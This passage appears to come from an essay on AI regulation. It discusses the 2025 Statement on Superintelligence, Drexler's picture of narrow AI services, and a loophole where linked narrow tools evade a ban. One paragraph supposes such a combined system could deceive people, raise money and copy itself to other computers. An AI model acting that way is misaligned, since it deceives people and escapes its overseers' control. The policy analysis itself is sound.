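In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. They are very unlikely to share a theory of what is wrong with AI, so the statement is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement.

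It also has the vagueness that Stix and Maas feared. The statement doesn't specify how an inspector would recognise a superintelligence before it was finished, or who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. That may be acceptable in a petition, but a legislature would have to settle both points.

Newsom's objection applies to these proposals too. A ban on general AI would not cover the Dutch risk model, police face searches or biological design tools. Aguirre does want some safety rules for less general systems, and people who sign the statement can still support other laws. But if campaigners describe narrow tools as the safe alternative, officials may find it harder to justify separate bans on some of them.

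Eric Drexler described a more basic difficulty in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He questioned the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals, and pictured instead a large collection of services that each do a limited task. One might translate, another write software and another design circuits, while others develop new services when customers need them. Together they could do almost any mental work, even if no single service were general.

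Drexler's picture partly supports Aguirre. If separate services can cure diseases and design better batteries, people lose little by refusing to build one system that does everything. Each service would also have a limited job and limited time to do it, and would have no reason to resist being switched off. Such services are probably safer than a single agent with long-term plans.

The same picture shows a loophole in any ban applied to one system at a time. A company could link a planning program, a coding program, a program that writes persuasive emails and one that makes payments, then add a fifth that divides up the work and tries again when something fails. Each of the five could pass as a narrow tool and stay below the cap on training. The combination might still be able to raise money, deceive people and copy itself to other computers.

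AI companies have not generally followed Drexler's plan. They have trained very general models and then given them tools, because one model that can do many jobs is convenient for the companies and their customers. But under a ban, a company that wanted the abilities of AGI without the legal status would have good reason to divide its product into narrow parts.

Legislators could close the loophole by treating everything that works together as one system, whoever supplied the parts, and by testing what the whole system can do without a person's approval. Aguirre's definition would allow this because it does not require a single model. Regulators would then have difficulty applying the rule to ordinary businesses. A bank that connects its fraud detector, payments software and customer-service chatbot has also combined several narrow services into something more general, and the regulator would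 have to decide how many more connections the bank could make before it needed permission.
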